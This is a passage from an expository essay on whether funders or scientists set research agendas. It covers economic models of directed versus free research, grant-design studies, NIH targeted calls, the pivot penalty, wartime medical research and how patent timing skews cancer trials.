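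*Partners in Science* (Kohler, 1991) describes a partnership between foundation officers and entrepreneurial academics. This account fits the history better than the view that either group chose the problems alone. The officers had money and a view of the whole field, and the scientists had ideas and knew what was feasible. The partnership also changed how laboratory scientists worked and made their careers, so it does not quite match Polanyi's picture.

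The Foundation probably made molecular biology grow earlier and faster, with better instruments, than it would have otherwise. It is harder to say how much of that came from steering researchers toward the field. That depends on what Weaver's grant holders would have studied if Spoehr had stayed and spent the money on forests, which a list of grants doesn't show.

### Students and newcomers

The view is most plausible for established researchers. They have reputations, other possible funders and perhaps an existing grant from which they can divert money to other work. They would also lose expertise by changing topic, and economists have since tried to measure that loss.

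Polanyi says that there is "no longer any superior" above a scientist who has become independent, but that established scientists control the training of novices. A student's first problem often comes from a supervisor, who can offer a paid place only if someone has funded it. Even Stern's biologists, who had finished their doctorates and could compare several offers, chose among jobs that employers had already decided to create.

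Someone defending the view could reply that newcomers choose too. Students may join a well-funded field because it is exciting, and it may be well funded for the same reason. Polanyi wants money to go to the "growing points of science", so in his ideal system funding and enthusiasm would rise together. Not every newcomer, then, is evidence of the funder's influence, but a student equally happy with two problems will probably take the one that comes with a salary.

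Small effects on newcomers add up. Take the field of 100 researchers again, with 20 on topic A, but suppose that it doesn't grow and nobody changes topic. Four of the original researchers retire each year, in proportion to the size of each topic, and only topic A has money for replacements. After ten years, 12 of the original 20 still work on A and 40 newcomers have joined them, so the topic's share has risen from 20% to 52%.

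## The view that the terms of the money matter more than its source

People who hold the third view think the terms of the money matter more than its source. The terms are the conditions attached to funding: how long it lasts, who controls the project, how the funder judges success, and who may publish or own the results. If a software company gave a biologist seven years of money, let her choose her own problems and never asked to see a draft, people who hold this view would expect her to do much the same research as she would with a similar grant from a foundation. A single funder can also change its terms, as the Rockefeller charities did when they moved from endowments to Weaver's programme.

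### When it pays to direct scientists

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built a model in which universities and companies differ mainly in who decides how to do the research. Nelson and Arrow had argued for public funding because research has benefits that companies can't charge for. Aghion and colleagues excluded that problem by assuming that a company can fully own an idea at any stage.

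In the model, a new product such as a drug starts as an idea and can be sold only if several stages of research all succeed. At each stage a scientist studies the idea as it stands and then chooses or is assigned one of two approaches. The practical approach may carry the idea to the next stage. The alternative may interest her more, but it can't advance the project. Nobody knows which she will prefer until she has seen the idea. A university lets her choose, while a company makes her take the practical approach and has to pay her more because she may have to do work she dislikes.

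Call the chance that the practical approach succeeds *p*, the chance that a free scientist prefers it *a*, and the value of reaching the next stage *V*. In the simplest version, one scientist works at each stage. With a company scientist, the stage is worth *p* × *V* minus her pay. With a university scientist it is worth *a* × *p* × *V* minus her lower pay, since she takes the practical approach only some of the time. Directing the scientist is therefore better when

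(1 − *a*) × *p* × *V* > the pay gap.

If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.6 and the pay gap is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × *V*, so direction is worthwhile when *V*, the value of the next stage, is more than 1.5.

Suppose a project's finished product is worth 10, a university scientist costs 0.1 per stage and a company scientist costs 0.4. The calculation starts with the last stage and works backwards, because the value of reaching a stage is the project's value from that point on under the better arrangement.

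| Stage | Value of reaching the next stage | Worth if directed | Worth if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 10 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.125 | 0.065 |

A company would lose money on the first stage and so would never start the project. The project is worth doing if a university does the first stage and a company takes over from stage 2. Aghion and colleagues prove that stages in which researchers are free to choose their work should always come before stages in which they are directed, even if some stages are much harder than others.

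The pay gap also depends on *a*. If a scientist would need an extra *z* to take an approach she is certain to dislike, a company has to offer her an extra (1 − *a*) × *z*, because she will dislike its approach a fraction 1 − *a* of the time. The condition then reduces to *p* × *V* > *z*, where *z* is 0.75 in the example. The threshold doesn't depend on how often free scientists choose the useful approach, because if they choose it more often, a company gains less by directing them but also has less to compensate them for.

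Aghion and colleagues illustrate the argument with a ten-stage drug project worth $10 billion. If the first stage succeeds, there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine do too, so the first success is worth roughly $10 million. They suggest that freedom may well be better at this stage if academics cost $100,000 a year and company scientists $200,000, but that depends on the size of the team. With *p* and *a* as above, directing the first stage adds about $2 million in expected value, enough to cover the extra pay of 20 company scientists for a year. If the stage needed only five scientists, a company could do better than a university. At the last stage, direction adds $2 billion, which is far more than the difference in pay.

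The real pay gap also seems smaller than in this illustration. Aghion and colleagues put Stern's estimate for biologists at 20–30% of salary. They think this understates the cost of directing research, because Stern could observe only people who would consider both sorts of job, not scientists who would refuse company work at any salary, and because companies also have to pay supervisors.

The model depends more heavily on scientists having similar tastes. In the basic version, all the scientists at a stage prefer the same approach, so a university that hires more of them can't be sure that anyone will do the useful work. If their tastes were independent, a university that hired a large group could expect about 60% of them to choose the practical approach. With the pay in the table, each useful scientist would then cost about 0.17 in a university and 0.4 in a company, so freedom would be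 better even at the last stage. Aghion and colleagues say any positive correlation in tastes is enough for their argument. Some correlation seems likely, since scientists in a field tend to find the same things exciting.

### What happens when a company takes over early

A company may buy an idea as soon as it expects any profit, which can be earlier than is best for society. In another version of the model, several scientists can work on a stage independently, and each extra scientist raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Aghion and colleagues give an example with eight stages, in which the project does best if the first three are free and the last five directed. It then has a 7.8% chance of reaching the market. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, mostly because it hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The example exaggerates the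 contrast by assuming that academics cost nothing, so a university can hire as many as it likes.

Early ownership can also narrow the choice of problems. The alternative approach may sometimes lead to a new line of research instead of nowhere. Suppose a company owns an idea that could lead to either an applied project two stages from a product or a more basic one five stages away. With the pay and chances in the table, the basic project would lose money under company direction even if its product were worth 24, but it would be worth doing if researchers were free of that direction in the first stage. The company would put everyone on the applied project, while academics with access to the same idea would tend to make some progress on both.

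As suggestive evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital. Only one changed its main line of business between its first business plan and three years after it went public. But all 49 had succeeded well enough to go public, so their original plans had probably worked. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later applied the staged model to mouse genetics, where it implies that private researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects.

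### Paying people to try something new

A scientist who is free to choose her approach may still avoid risky work if failure would mean losing the next grant. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studied how to pay someone to explore when the payer can see whether the work succeeded but not what the person tried. His model covers managers and employees as well as researchers.

This invented case has the same structure. An established method works half the time. There is a 35% chance that a new method always works and a 65% chance that it never works. A scientist makes one attempt a year for two years. If she starts with the new method, she keeps it if it works and switches to the established one if it fails. The table gives the average number of successes she would be paid for.

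| What the payer rewards | Starts with the new method | Stays with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| Success in either year | 1.025 | 1.00 |
| Success in either year, but funding ends if the first year fails | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Success in the second year only | 0.675 | 0.50 |

The new method produces slightly more successes over two years, so the payer should want the researcher to try it. But the threat of losing her funding after one bad year is enough to keep her on the old method. If the payer ignores the first year's results, she clearly does best by trying the new method, because what she learns in the first year helps her in the second.

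Manso shows that, in general, the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and rewards long-run success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. A fixed salary wouldn't work in his model, because research takes effort and the scientist would earn as much by doing nothing. Sometimes the payer should even reward an early failure, if it is better evidence than two successes that the scientist tried something new. In the invented case, an early failure is slightly weaker evidence than two successes, because it is 1.3 times as likely with the new method as with the old, while two successes are 1.4 times as likely.

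The payer also has to commit in advance. Manso shows that a series of short contracts is as good as a long one for getting people to repeat a familiar method. Short contracts are always worse for exploration, and if the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of them will get anyone to try it. So a one-year grant that the funder may renew six times isn't equivalent to a seven-year grant. The threat of ending the money does discourage idleness, so a funder that worries more about wasted money than about timid projects might reasonably keep it.

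Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 379 people who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The most profitable location was by the school, but it needed a different recipe and price. Of the people who received half the profits from only the last ten rounds, 80% finished in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who received half the profits from every round. When Ederer and Manso changed the first contract so that the game could end early after poor profits, the share fell to 45%.

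Ederer and Manso assigned the contracts, so the differences don't come from adventurous people choosing contracts that encourage exploration. But a session took about an hour, and there was a better location for participants to find. A scientist may explore for seven years and find nothing, and her next employer may be less tolerant of that than her funder.

### How much a longer grant changes

Professors' own predictions give this view less support. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed professors across the main fields of science at the 150 American universities with the most research money. They offered each professor an imaginary grant of random size and length, for any project, and asked how it would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take on risky projects but had no such effect on those without tenure, perhaps because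 they could lose their jobs before a long grant ended.

The effects were also small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30%, about as much as funders realistically might, changed a professor's chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors cared much more about money than time, and would give up only about $50,000 on average for an extra year. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who seeks funding more than what people do once they have it.

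The professors were answering questions about hypothetical grants, and many could expect other grants if this one ran out. The survey also varied only the size and length of the grant. Everyone could spend the money on any project, so the results are little evidence of how choosing a problem differs from being assigned one. Real grants are hard to learn from too, because the usual comparison is between the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH, whose grants differ in length, size and freedom all at once.

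### Rules on patents and publication

Funding terms can change a field's research direction through selection alone. Gans and Murray show this in a model where scientists can accept or refuse funding. A public funder can judge a project's scientific merit but not its commercial value. It always requires publication and decides whether grant holders may also patent their results or profit from them.

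In a hypothetical example, four projects cost the same, and the public funder can afford two. It picks the two with the most merit from those whose scientists apply.

| Project | Merit | Commercial value | If public grants forbid profit | If public grants allow profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Highest | High | Company pays, results published | Public grant |
| B | High | None | Public grant | Public grant |
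| C | Moderate | None | Public grant | Nobody pays |
| D | Low | High | Company pays, results secret | Company pays, results secret |

Under the stricter rule, the scientist on project A prefers a company's money. The company lets her publish, although this helps its rivals a little, because she values publishing enough to accept lower pay. That leaves public money for B and C. When the public funder drops the rule, the scientist on A takes a public grant and C gets nothing. The field loses a line of research, even though the funder still looks for the same things and no scientist has changed topic.

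The funder could avoid this by rejecting A if it knew a company would pay for it. Since it doesn't know, Gans and Murray suggest offering a choice between full funding without patents and partial funding with them. Scientists with lucrative projects would then bring in some private money, and the public budget could fund more projects.

Gans and Murray apply the model to the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities own patents on federally funded research. Under the model, the Act would encourage patents on less promising work, and there is evidence that the average quality of university patents fell. But they report little evidence that the Act changed the number or mix of research projects, the effect that would matter most for research direction.

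### Whether a company can promise freedom

If terms matter more than source, a company that offers long grants with few restrictions should get work like a foundation's, and a foundation that stops paying when researchers miss yearly targets should get work like a company's. Work funded by the same payer should also differ greatly from grant to grant, since the terms can vary widely. Within the federal government, Gans and Murray describe the National Science Foundation as mostly giving grants of about three years for projects that scientists propose. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invites proposals on problems it has defined, and in rare cases can restrict publication after the work is finished. Among foundations, Howard Hughes gives scientists long-term support, while the Gates Foundation has offered $100,000 grants for unorthodox ideas on obstacles that it names.

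Critics can reply that payers choose terms that serve their own interests, so the terms usually depend on the source. Aghion and colleagues give a good reason to think so. A company can promise a scientist freedom when it hires her, but once her idea looks valuable, the owner gains by taking control, for example by buying only the equipment that suits the practical approach. They acknowledge that 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, and explain that a manager must put in effort to learn enough about a project to give useful orders. That effort is more worthwhile when a product is nearly ready, so control tightens as the work advances. And since the company sets her pay before the manager decides how closely to supervise, the scientist can't count on being left alone. University administrators don't share in the profits and have much less reason to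 interfere. In this account, a university can credibly offer freedom because it is a nonprofit, so the source determines the terms.

Manso also thinks large companies struggle to make such promises believable. Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge to expect 30% of its experiments to fail. In the first year only 10% did. The team's leader said they were trying to win acceptance within the bank, which too many failures would prevent.

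Company money comes with more secrecy on average. In a survey of life scientists at leading American universities that Gans and Murray cite, 14.5% of those with industry support said their research had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without. But more than 85% of the scientists with industry support reported none, so company money often comes without this restriction.

Universities are one reason for that, because they negotiate terms too. Gans and Murray examined the standard contracts that 20 American universities offer to company sponsors. Every university with rules on publication let the sponsor read a paper before publication. Most gave it 30 days, with an extension of one or two months, but some allowed extensions of up to 180 days. Five allowed full disclosure of the results, while ten let the sponsor withhold information it had marked as confidential. A company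 could therefore get noticeably different terms for the same project at a different university. A company that can't credibly promise its own staff freedom may be able to promise researchers freedom by giving the money to a university and signing away control.

The company still decides whom to pay. A foundation and a company could offer identical seven-year grants and get different research because each picked people whose plans it already liked, as the drug company does in Holman and Bruner's model. To separate the effect of terms from that of source, a researcher would need to compare similar scientists on free and directed grants from both kinds of funder. Few funders offer enough variety for that. Among roughly 222,000 American university grants that Myers and Tham examined, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. Studying one funder that changed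 its terms for only some scientists would be easier, but it could establish only that terms matter, not that they matter more than who is paying.

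## Can money move scientists to new problems?

If funders set the agenda, a well-funded call for proposals on a new topic should draw scientists away from their old ones. If researchers set it, the call should mostly attract those already working on similar topics. The NIH is a good place to test this because it runs targeted calls alongside its open competitions and keeps records of who applied to each.

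In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used those records to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. He concluded that even a small change is expensive.

### What a change of topic costs

In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything related to health. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, though staff tend to cover these requests in broader calls. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call covering many dangerous microbes.

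To measure how far a call was from a scientist's earlier work, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. Like simpler text-similarity measures, it counts rare topics for more. Each topic in a document has a weight:

weight = intensity of use × √(1 / frequency of the topic).

For each topic, the algorithm multiplies the topic's weights in the two documents, then adds the products to get a similarity score. Suppose two documents both discuss mice, which appear in one document in 100, and Zika, which appears in one in 10,000. If the intensity is 1 throughout, mice add 10 × 10 = 100 to the score and Zika adds 100 × 100 = 10,000.

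Myers compared scientists' earlier papers with the funding calls and with the scientists' new grant applications. Earlier studies of changes in research direction had relied on publications, so they missed scientists who tried to move to new problems and failed.

His data included about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and scientists applied in only about one pairing in 1,800. A call one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, about three times the average rate. One standard deviation more money raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000, or 2.4 in 10,000 without adjusting for the extra rivals that more money attracts.

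Most of the response came from scientists whose work was already very similar to the call. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Myers gives the example of a virologist whose latest project tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If she moved as far as the average NIH applicant does, her next project might test a DNA vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be one standard deviation closer to her old work. Myers's estimates imply that she would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to choose the HIV-relative project over the dengue one. The average grant in one of his samples was worth about $1.9 million over its lifetime, so with the same chance of winning, she would need a grant of nearly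 $8 million. Both projects test vaccines in rhesus monkeys, and most people outside the field would call them the same kind of work.

The NIH pays far less extra than that. Over their lifetime, targeted grants were about 8% larger than open grants in the same research area and period, and about 12% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. That might persuade someone to adjust a project, but it is far too little to pay for the virologist's move. With so little extra money, the calls must mostly attract scientists whose work is already close to the topic, so they act more by selecting scientists than by redirecting them.

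The difference in expected awards provides a second way to estimate the cost of changing topic. If changing topic were free, scientists would enter the better-paying competition until the expected awards were equal. A lasting gap shows how much more they need to be paid to change topic, provided they have no other reason to avoid the calls. But NIH staff aim calls at neglected areas, and scientists may neglect an area because they find it dull. Part of the gap would then compensate them for dull work, and the estimate would understate how effective money is at changing what scientists study.

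### What grant winners do next

Myers estimated how winning a grant affects a scientist by approximately comparing winners and losers whom reviewers had rated equally. To do this, he used a measure of how far each application was from being funded. With his fullest set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of a scientist's later papers by about 7%. Impact factor measures how often other researchers cite the journal a paper appears in.

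Targeted grants led to more publications than open ones. Mancuso and Broström (2023), summarizing Myers's results in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, attribute this to the kinds of science and scientists that the calls attract. The averages for all applicants, including those who weren't funded, fit that explanation. Before the funding decision, applicants to both kinds of competition had published about 17 papers on average as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3, and applicants to open calls 9.0. Myers thinks these more productive scientists may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research. A targeted call could therefore be good value for a funder even if it hardly changed anyone's plans.

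Winners of targeted grants at first published papers close to the topic of the call, but Mancuso and Broström report that the similarity fell again within a few years. The scientists may have answered the question and moved on, or they may have returned to the work that could most easily win them their next grant. If the second explanation is right, a funder that wants a lasting change has to keep paying for it or bring in people who already know the new topic well.

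The targeted calls didn't bring in many new grant holders. About 20% of their applicants were new investigators, versus 26% in open competitions. These figures exclude students and postdocs working on the grants, however. An established professor who adjusts her topic for only four years may train several people who keep working on the new topic throughout their careers.

### Losers who moved as much as winners

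Mancuso and Broström tested the effect of winning funding more directly, using 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They compared winners and losers with similar scientists who hadn't applied, and measured how similar each person's papers from before and after the call were to its text.

Applicants moved towards the call more than non-applicants did, but winners didn't move faster than losers by a statistically detectable amount. In an invented example, non-applicants' average similarity to the call rises from 0.20 to 0.21, while that of both winners and losers rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Applying then goes with an extra shift of 0.03, and winning the grant adds no further shift.

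The call may still have had an influence. Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators, and that those who lose may find other money or do a smaller version of the project. If so, the foundation would have influenced the work of people it didn't fund. But the same pattern would appear if scientists applied because they were already turning towards the topic, and matching on past papers can't rule that out.

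The lack of any extra shift was especially striking among junior winners, which counts against the idea that money mainly influences people early in their careers. However, scientists who can compete for these grants have already chosen a specialty, unlike students looking for a first project.

The Swedish and American results differ, at least at first, on what winning a grant does. The size of the grants and the other money available to losing applicants may both matter. If losing applicants could easily find another sponsor in Sweden but not in the United States, winning would change the topic of more papers in the United States, even if scientists in both countries were equally attached to their old work.

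### Why scientists resist moving

Biomedical scientists have practical reasons to keep working on the same subject. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and a scientist who has spent years learning one subject is less able to judge ideas in another.

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured what happens to scientists who move to new problems. They studied 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million American patents, and scored how far each one was from its authors' earlier work. Nature Asia (2025) reports that papers further from earlier work were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%. The pattern was similar for patents.

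This helps explain why a small change of topic might require a large grant. The grant has to cover the work and make up for the weaker record the scientist expects to have when she next applies for a job or grant. If a foundation judged its grant holders by citations, it would penalise them for changing topics as it had asked.

Some of the penalty may have other causes. Scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to change topic, and they might have had fewer citations whatever they worked on. Readers may also overlook a good paper by someone they have never heard of.

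The COVID-19 pandemic led many researchers to change topic. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than other work on average, because so many people wanted the information. But their impact fell markedly the further the authors had moved from their old fields.

A topic in great demand can be worth moving to despite the penalty. Suppose an ecologist's papers usually get 10 citations and a virologist's paper on the pandemic gets 30. If switching fields halves the citations a pandemic paper would get, the ecologist's gets 15, which is more than her usual 10. If switching cuts them by 70%, hers gets 9, and she would have done slightly better to stay in ecology. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) describes even the extreme interest in COVID-19 as too little to overcome the penalty.

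So many scientists changed topic anyway that citations can't have been their only concern. The pandemic is good evidence that scientists can change topic quickly, but funding, public attention and the wish to help all increased at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to money.

### What German professors told a survey about company money

Companies don't usually publish calls for proposals that a researcher can compare with later papers. Blandinières and Pellens (2021), in *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda*, used a 2011 survey that asked German professors how they chose topics and covered their work in 2008–10. Their sample of 1,331 professors excludes the social sciences and humanities, universities of applied sciences, and anyone who gave incomplete answers. On average, these professors got 9% of their external research money from industry, but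 more than half got none.

Professors with more industry money were more likely to choose topics for their potential to transfer knowledge or technology to users. Each extra 10 percentage points of industry funding was associated with a four-point higher chance of calling this reason important and a 1.7-point lower chance of choosing topics because they contribute to scientific discussion. Among professors with any industry money, the average share was 22%, so the typical difference between them and professors without it was about nine points for the first reason and four for the second.

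Overall, 85% of the professors said contributing to scientific discussion was important, as did 83% of those who cared about transfer. Many evidently saw no conflict between the two, so caring about transfer hardly meant a wholesale change of values.

Industry funding had its largest association with where professors looked for money for new topics. A 10-point increase in industry funding was associated with an 8.3-point rise in the chance of naming industry as an important source of that money. Although this was the largest association, it is the weakest evidence that funding steers research, since professors with company sponsors would naturally think of them when asked who pays. There was no matching fall in the chance of naming the German Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of scientists' own proposals.

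The main weakness of the data, which Blandinières and Pellens acknowledge, is that each person was surveyed only once, so they can't see whether someone's priorities changed after the company money arrived. Companies may have been drawn to professors who already liked practical problems, in which case the figures exaggerate the effect of funding. Blandinières and Pellens got similar results from a statistical technique that uses uneven scatter in the data as a substitute for a natural experiment, and they conclude that selection doesn't explain the results. But the technique depends on assumptions about the scatter, and for the finding on scientific discussion, the data failed a standard check of the method.

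The survey also records professors' reasons for choosing topics, and those reasons could change while the professors keep working on the same problems. For example, a professor who has just written a proposal for a company has practised describing her work in terms that appeal to a company. Only 27% of the invited professors responded, and those with strong feelings about outside money may have been more likely to respond.

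The best evidence of resistance comes from a control question, in which a third of the professors said that an important reason for not seeking more external money was that funders' topics were uninteresting. They could turn money down perhaps because German universities also provide basic funding, which 44% of the sample considered an important source for new topics. In a system where every project needs a grant, researchers who dislike funders' topics might have to work on them anyway.

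### Wartime medicine

American medical research changed direction far more during the Second World War than targeted calls would suggest. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes how the government's Committee on Medical Research funded work on blood substitutes, malaria treatments, steroids and the mass production of penicillin. This was the first serious federal funding of medical research, and within a few years it produced advances that helped win the war and shaped drug development for decades.

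Besides announcing topics, the committee set priorities with the military, coordinated the research groups and the flow of knowledge between them, and paid for clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution as well as laboratory work. Some of this removed the usual obstacles to changing topic. A chemist who joined the malaria programme didn't have to build contacts in a new field alone, or wonder whether there would be a use for the results.

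Scientists also wanted to win the war, and Polanyi made an exception for this sort of emergency. Nobody can say how many would have joined the same programmes for the same money in peacetime, and there is no comparable group of scientists who were unaffected by the war.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research agency, stressed that many of its big successes also relied on basic research from before the war. Scientists could therefore work toward new goals without always having to learn a new science first, which was easier than starting a field from nothing. Bush concluded that peacetime money should go to basic research, with little political interference.

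Redirecting research during the war also had drawbacks. In 1946 Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the new NIH grants programme, wrote that "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed" to reach specific wartime objectives quickly. He thought such bypaths often led to more important findings than the main line of research. Many scientists had also resented political control of their work, and he promised them freedom from direction.

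The NIH began its grants programme by taking over 46 of the wartime committee's contracts. The money still came from the federal government, but the terms became almost the opposite of the wartime ones. In the 1960s Congressman Lawrence Fountain complained that the NIH gave investigators "unlimited freedom to change an approved research project" once they had a grant. A government that gives scientists this much freedom can't expect to move them to new problems as the wartime committee did, even with a much larger budget. This supports the view that the terms of funding matter more than its source, though peace had also removed the urgency that made strict terms acceptable.

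### When a funder takes the money away

The termination of American research grants in 2025 and 2026 could provide a test of whether losing money moves scientists to new problems. Myers's results suggest that scientists who lose a grant will look for other money to stay on the same topic before they consider a new one. If they find none, some may leave research.

Data on patents and papers won't show by themselves whether money moves scientists to new problems. Sampat describes an estimate of how many drug patents cite research that a 40% smaller NIH would not have funded. This is a way to measure what society might lose, but it doesn't show what the scientists would have worked on instead. To find that out, researchers would need to follow scientists whose grants were terminated and similar scientists whose grants continued, including any who stopped publishing.

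Suppose all 100 scientists working on a topic lose their grants. Three years later, 60 are still working on it with other money, 15 have changed topic and 25 have left research. The topic has lost 40% of its researchers, but only 15 of the 100 have moved to a new problem. Counting papers on the topic would not separate those who changed topic from those who left research. A count in the first year or two could miss both groups, because papers published then may report work that the grants had already paid for.

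Relabelling could also make text-similarity scores show a change of topic that never happened, if scientists removed words from their abstracts because they thought those words put a grant at risk. Checking the methods and data in the papers would be slower, but relabelling would be less likely to distort the result.

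## What governments, companies and foundations choose to fund in medicine

Myers's estimates suggest that an ordinary call for proposals won't move scientists far from their old subjects. But funders can also change medical research by deciding which projects go ahead, since large clinical trials need a sponsor. American drug companies spent $96 billion on R&D in 2023, about twice the NIH's budget, so it matters whether companies and the NIH want to fund the same kinds of research.

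### Deaths and revenue

*Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025) compares NIH and company research on 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019. Companies don't publish their spending by disease, so the paper counts the clinical trials they sponsored instead, which gives a small early-stage trial the same weight as a large late-stage one.

A 1% higher death toll from a disease was associated with 0.25% more NIH funding and 0.16% more company trials. Companies also ran more trials on diseases that patients and insurers spent more on treating, after allowing for deaths and the amount of published research. NIH funding had little relationship with that spending.

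Companies and the NIH also differed on diseases that kill Black Americans at a higher rate than White Americans. A one-point rise in the ratio of the two death rates was associated with 20% fewer company trials and 21% more NIH funding. Cabral and colleagues don't say whether the NIH deliberately fills gaps that companies leave or has other priorities. They also didn't follow any researchers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the money changed what researchers worked on (steering) or went to researchers already working on those problems (selection).

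Companies favour cancer above all other diseases. They and other sponsors ran 4,006 randomised trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, which reports these figures, suggests that high returns on cancer drugs may have drawn investment away from other diseases.

### Why companies prefer late-stage cancer

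Between about 2010 and 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for patients with the most advanced form. By then it had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer of any kind, and none to prevent lung cancer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) traces part of this imbalance to the timing of patents.

An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies almost always file before clinical trials begin, because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. The trials therefore use up some of those 20 years. Most cancer trials have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time if the patients would have lived for years without it. Budish and colleagues illustrate this with two prostate cancer trials from 2011. The last two rows of the table are a calculation based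 on their model.

| | Cancer that has spread | Cancer confined to one area |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival | about 20% | about 80% |
| Typical time researchers followed patients | 12.8 months | 9.1 years |
| Length of trial | 3 years | 18 years |
| Who paid | Cougar Biotechnology, a company | National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH |
| Patent left at the end, if filed at the start | 17 years | 2 years |
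| Share of the drug's useful life under patent | 58% | 10% |

The last row counts each year of use for 5% less than the year before, because people prefer benefits sooner and a better drug may come along. The formula is

share under patent = 1 − 0.95^(years of patent left).

Everyone would rather have a drug sooner, so a preference for short trials isn't necessarily a mistake. If society and the company both discount future value by 5% a year, a 15-year delay makes a drug worth 54% less to society and 92% less to the company, assuming competitors' copies end the company's profits when the patent expires. The calculation leaves out a 1984 law that extends some drug patents. It also leaves out a second cause in the model, managers who give too little weight to distant profits. Budish and colleagues can't tell which cause matters more.

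Budish and colleagues studied cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survive five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. When patients were grouped by type and stage of cancer, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

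Evidence from blood cancers helps to rule out the explanation that advanced cancer gets more trials just because it is easier to study or a better market. For leukaemia, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for survival. Doctors can check a patient's blood and bone marrow for signs of remission, so the trial can end without waiting to see how long people live. The number of trials fell as survival rose among other cancers, but not among blood cancers.

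Blood cancers could also be easier to treat for some unrelated reason. If so, they should have more trials than other cancers even where survival is short and a surrogate saves hardly any time. Budish and colleagues found that blood cancers with short survival had about as many trials as other cancers with equally short survival.

Surrogates would encourage any funder to run more trials, so this test doesn't show that companies behave differently from governments, but a direct comparison does. With each 10-point rise in survival, the number of privately funded trials fell by about 13%, compared with 8.6% for publicly funded ones. Around 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and public money paid for essentially all of them. The registry lists no sponsor for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison only if sponsors were missing more often at some survival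 rates than at others.

The six prevention drugs fit the same pattern. Two relied on publicly funded trials. One of these was tamoxifen, which companies already sold as a treatment for breast cancer. The other four used surrogate endpoints. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, only had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, presents its data as contradicting Budish and colleagues. Companies there mostly sponsored trials on breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and for most of these cancers, patients survive for a long time. But these cancers are also very common, so companies may have chosen them because they have many patients.

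### The cost of slow trials

To estimate how much life patients lose because of long trials, Budish and colleagues supposed that survival from other cancers had improved as much as survival from blood cancers did between 1973 and 2003. Five-year survival would then have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which they convert into about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, this adds up to 890,000 life-years.

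At $100,000 per life-year, the loss comes to $89 billion, but the 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes more than the harm done by patents or impatient managers, since faster trials would also have helped public funders.

Surrogate endpoints can mislead doctors if they don't predict survival well. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, studied 107 cancer drugs and doubted that the time saved was worth the loss of certainty. Trials that measured how many patients responded to a drug were 19 months shorter than trials that measured survival, according to the limbic, a medical news site. But surrogates save the least time when patients are likely to die soon, and most approvals are for late-stage cancer. In a sample of 39 approvals that Budish and colleagues examined, 25 were for late-stage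 cancer and four for early-stage. Chen and colleagues could not measure the time surrogates would have saved on early-stage drugs that companies never developed.

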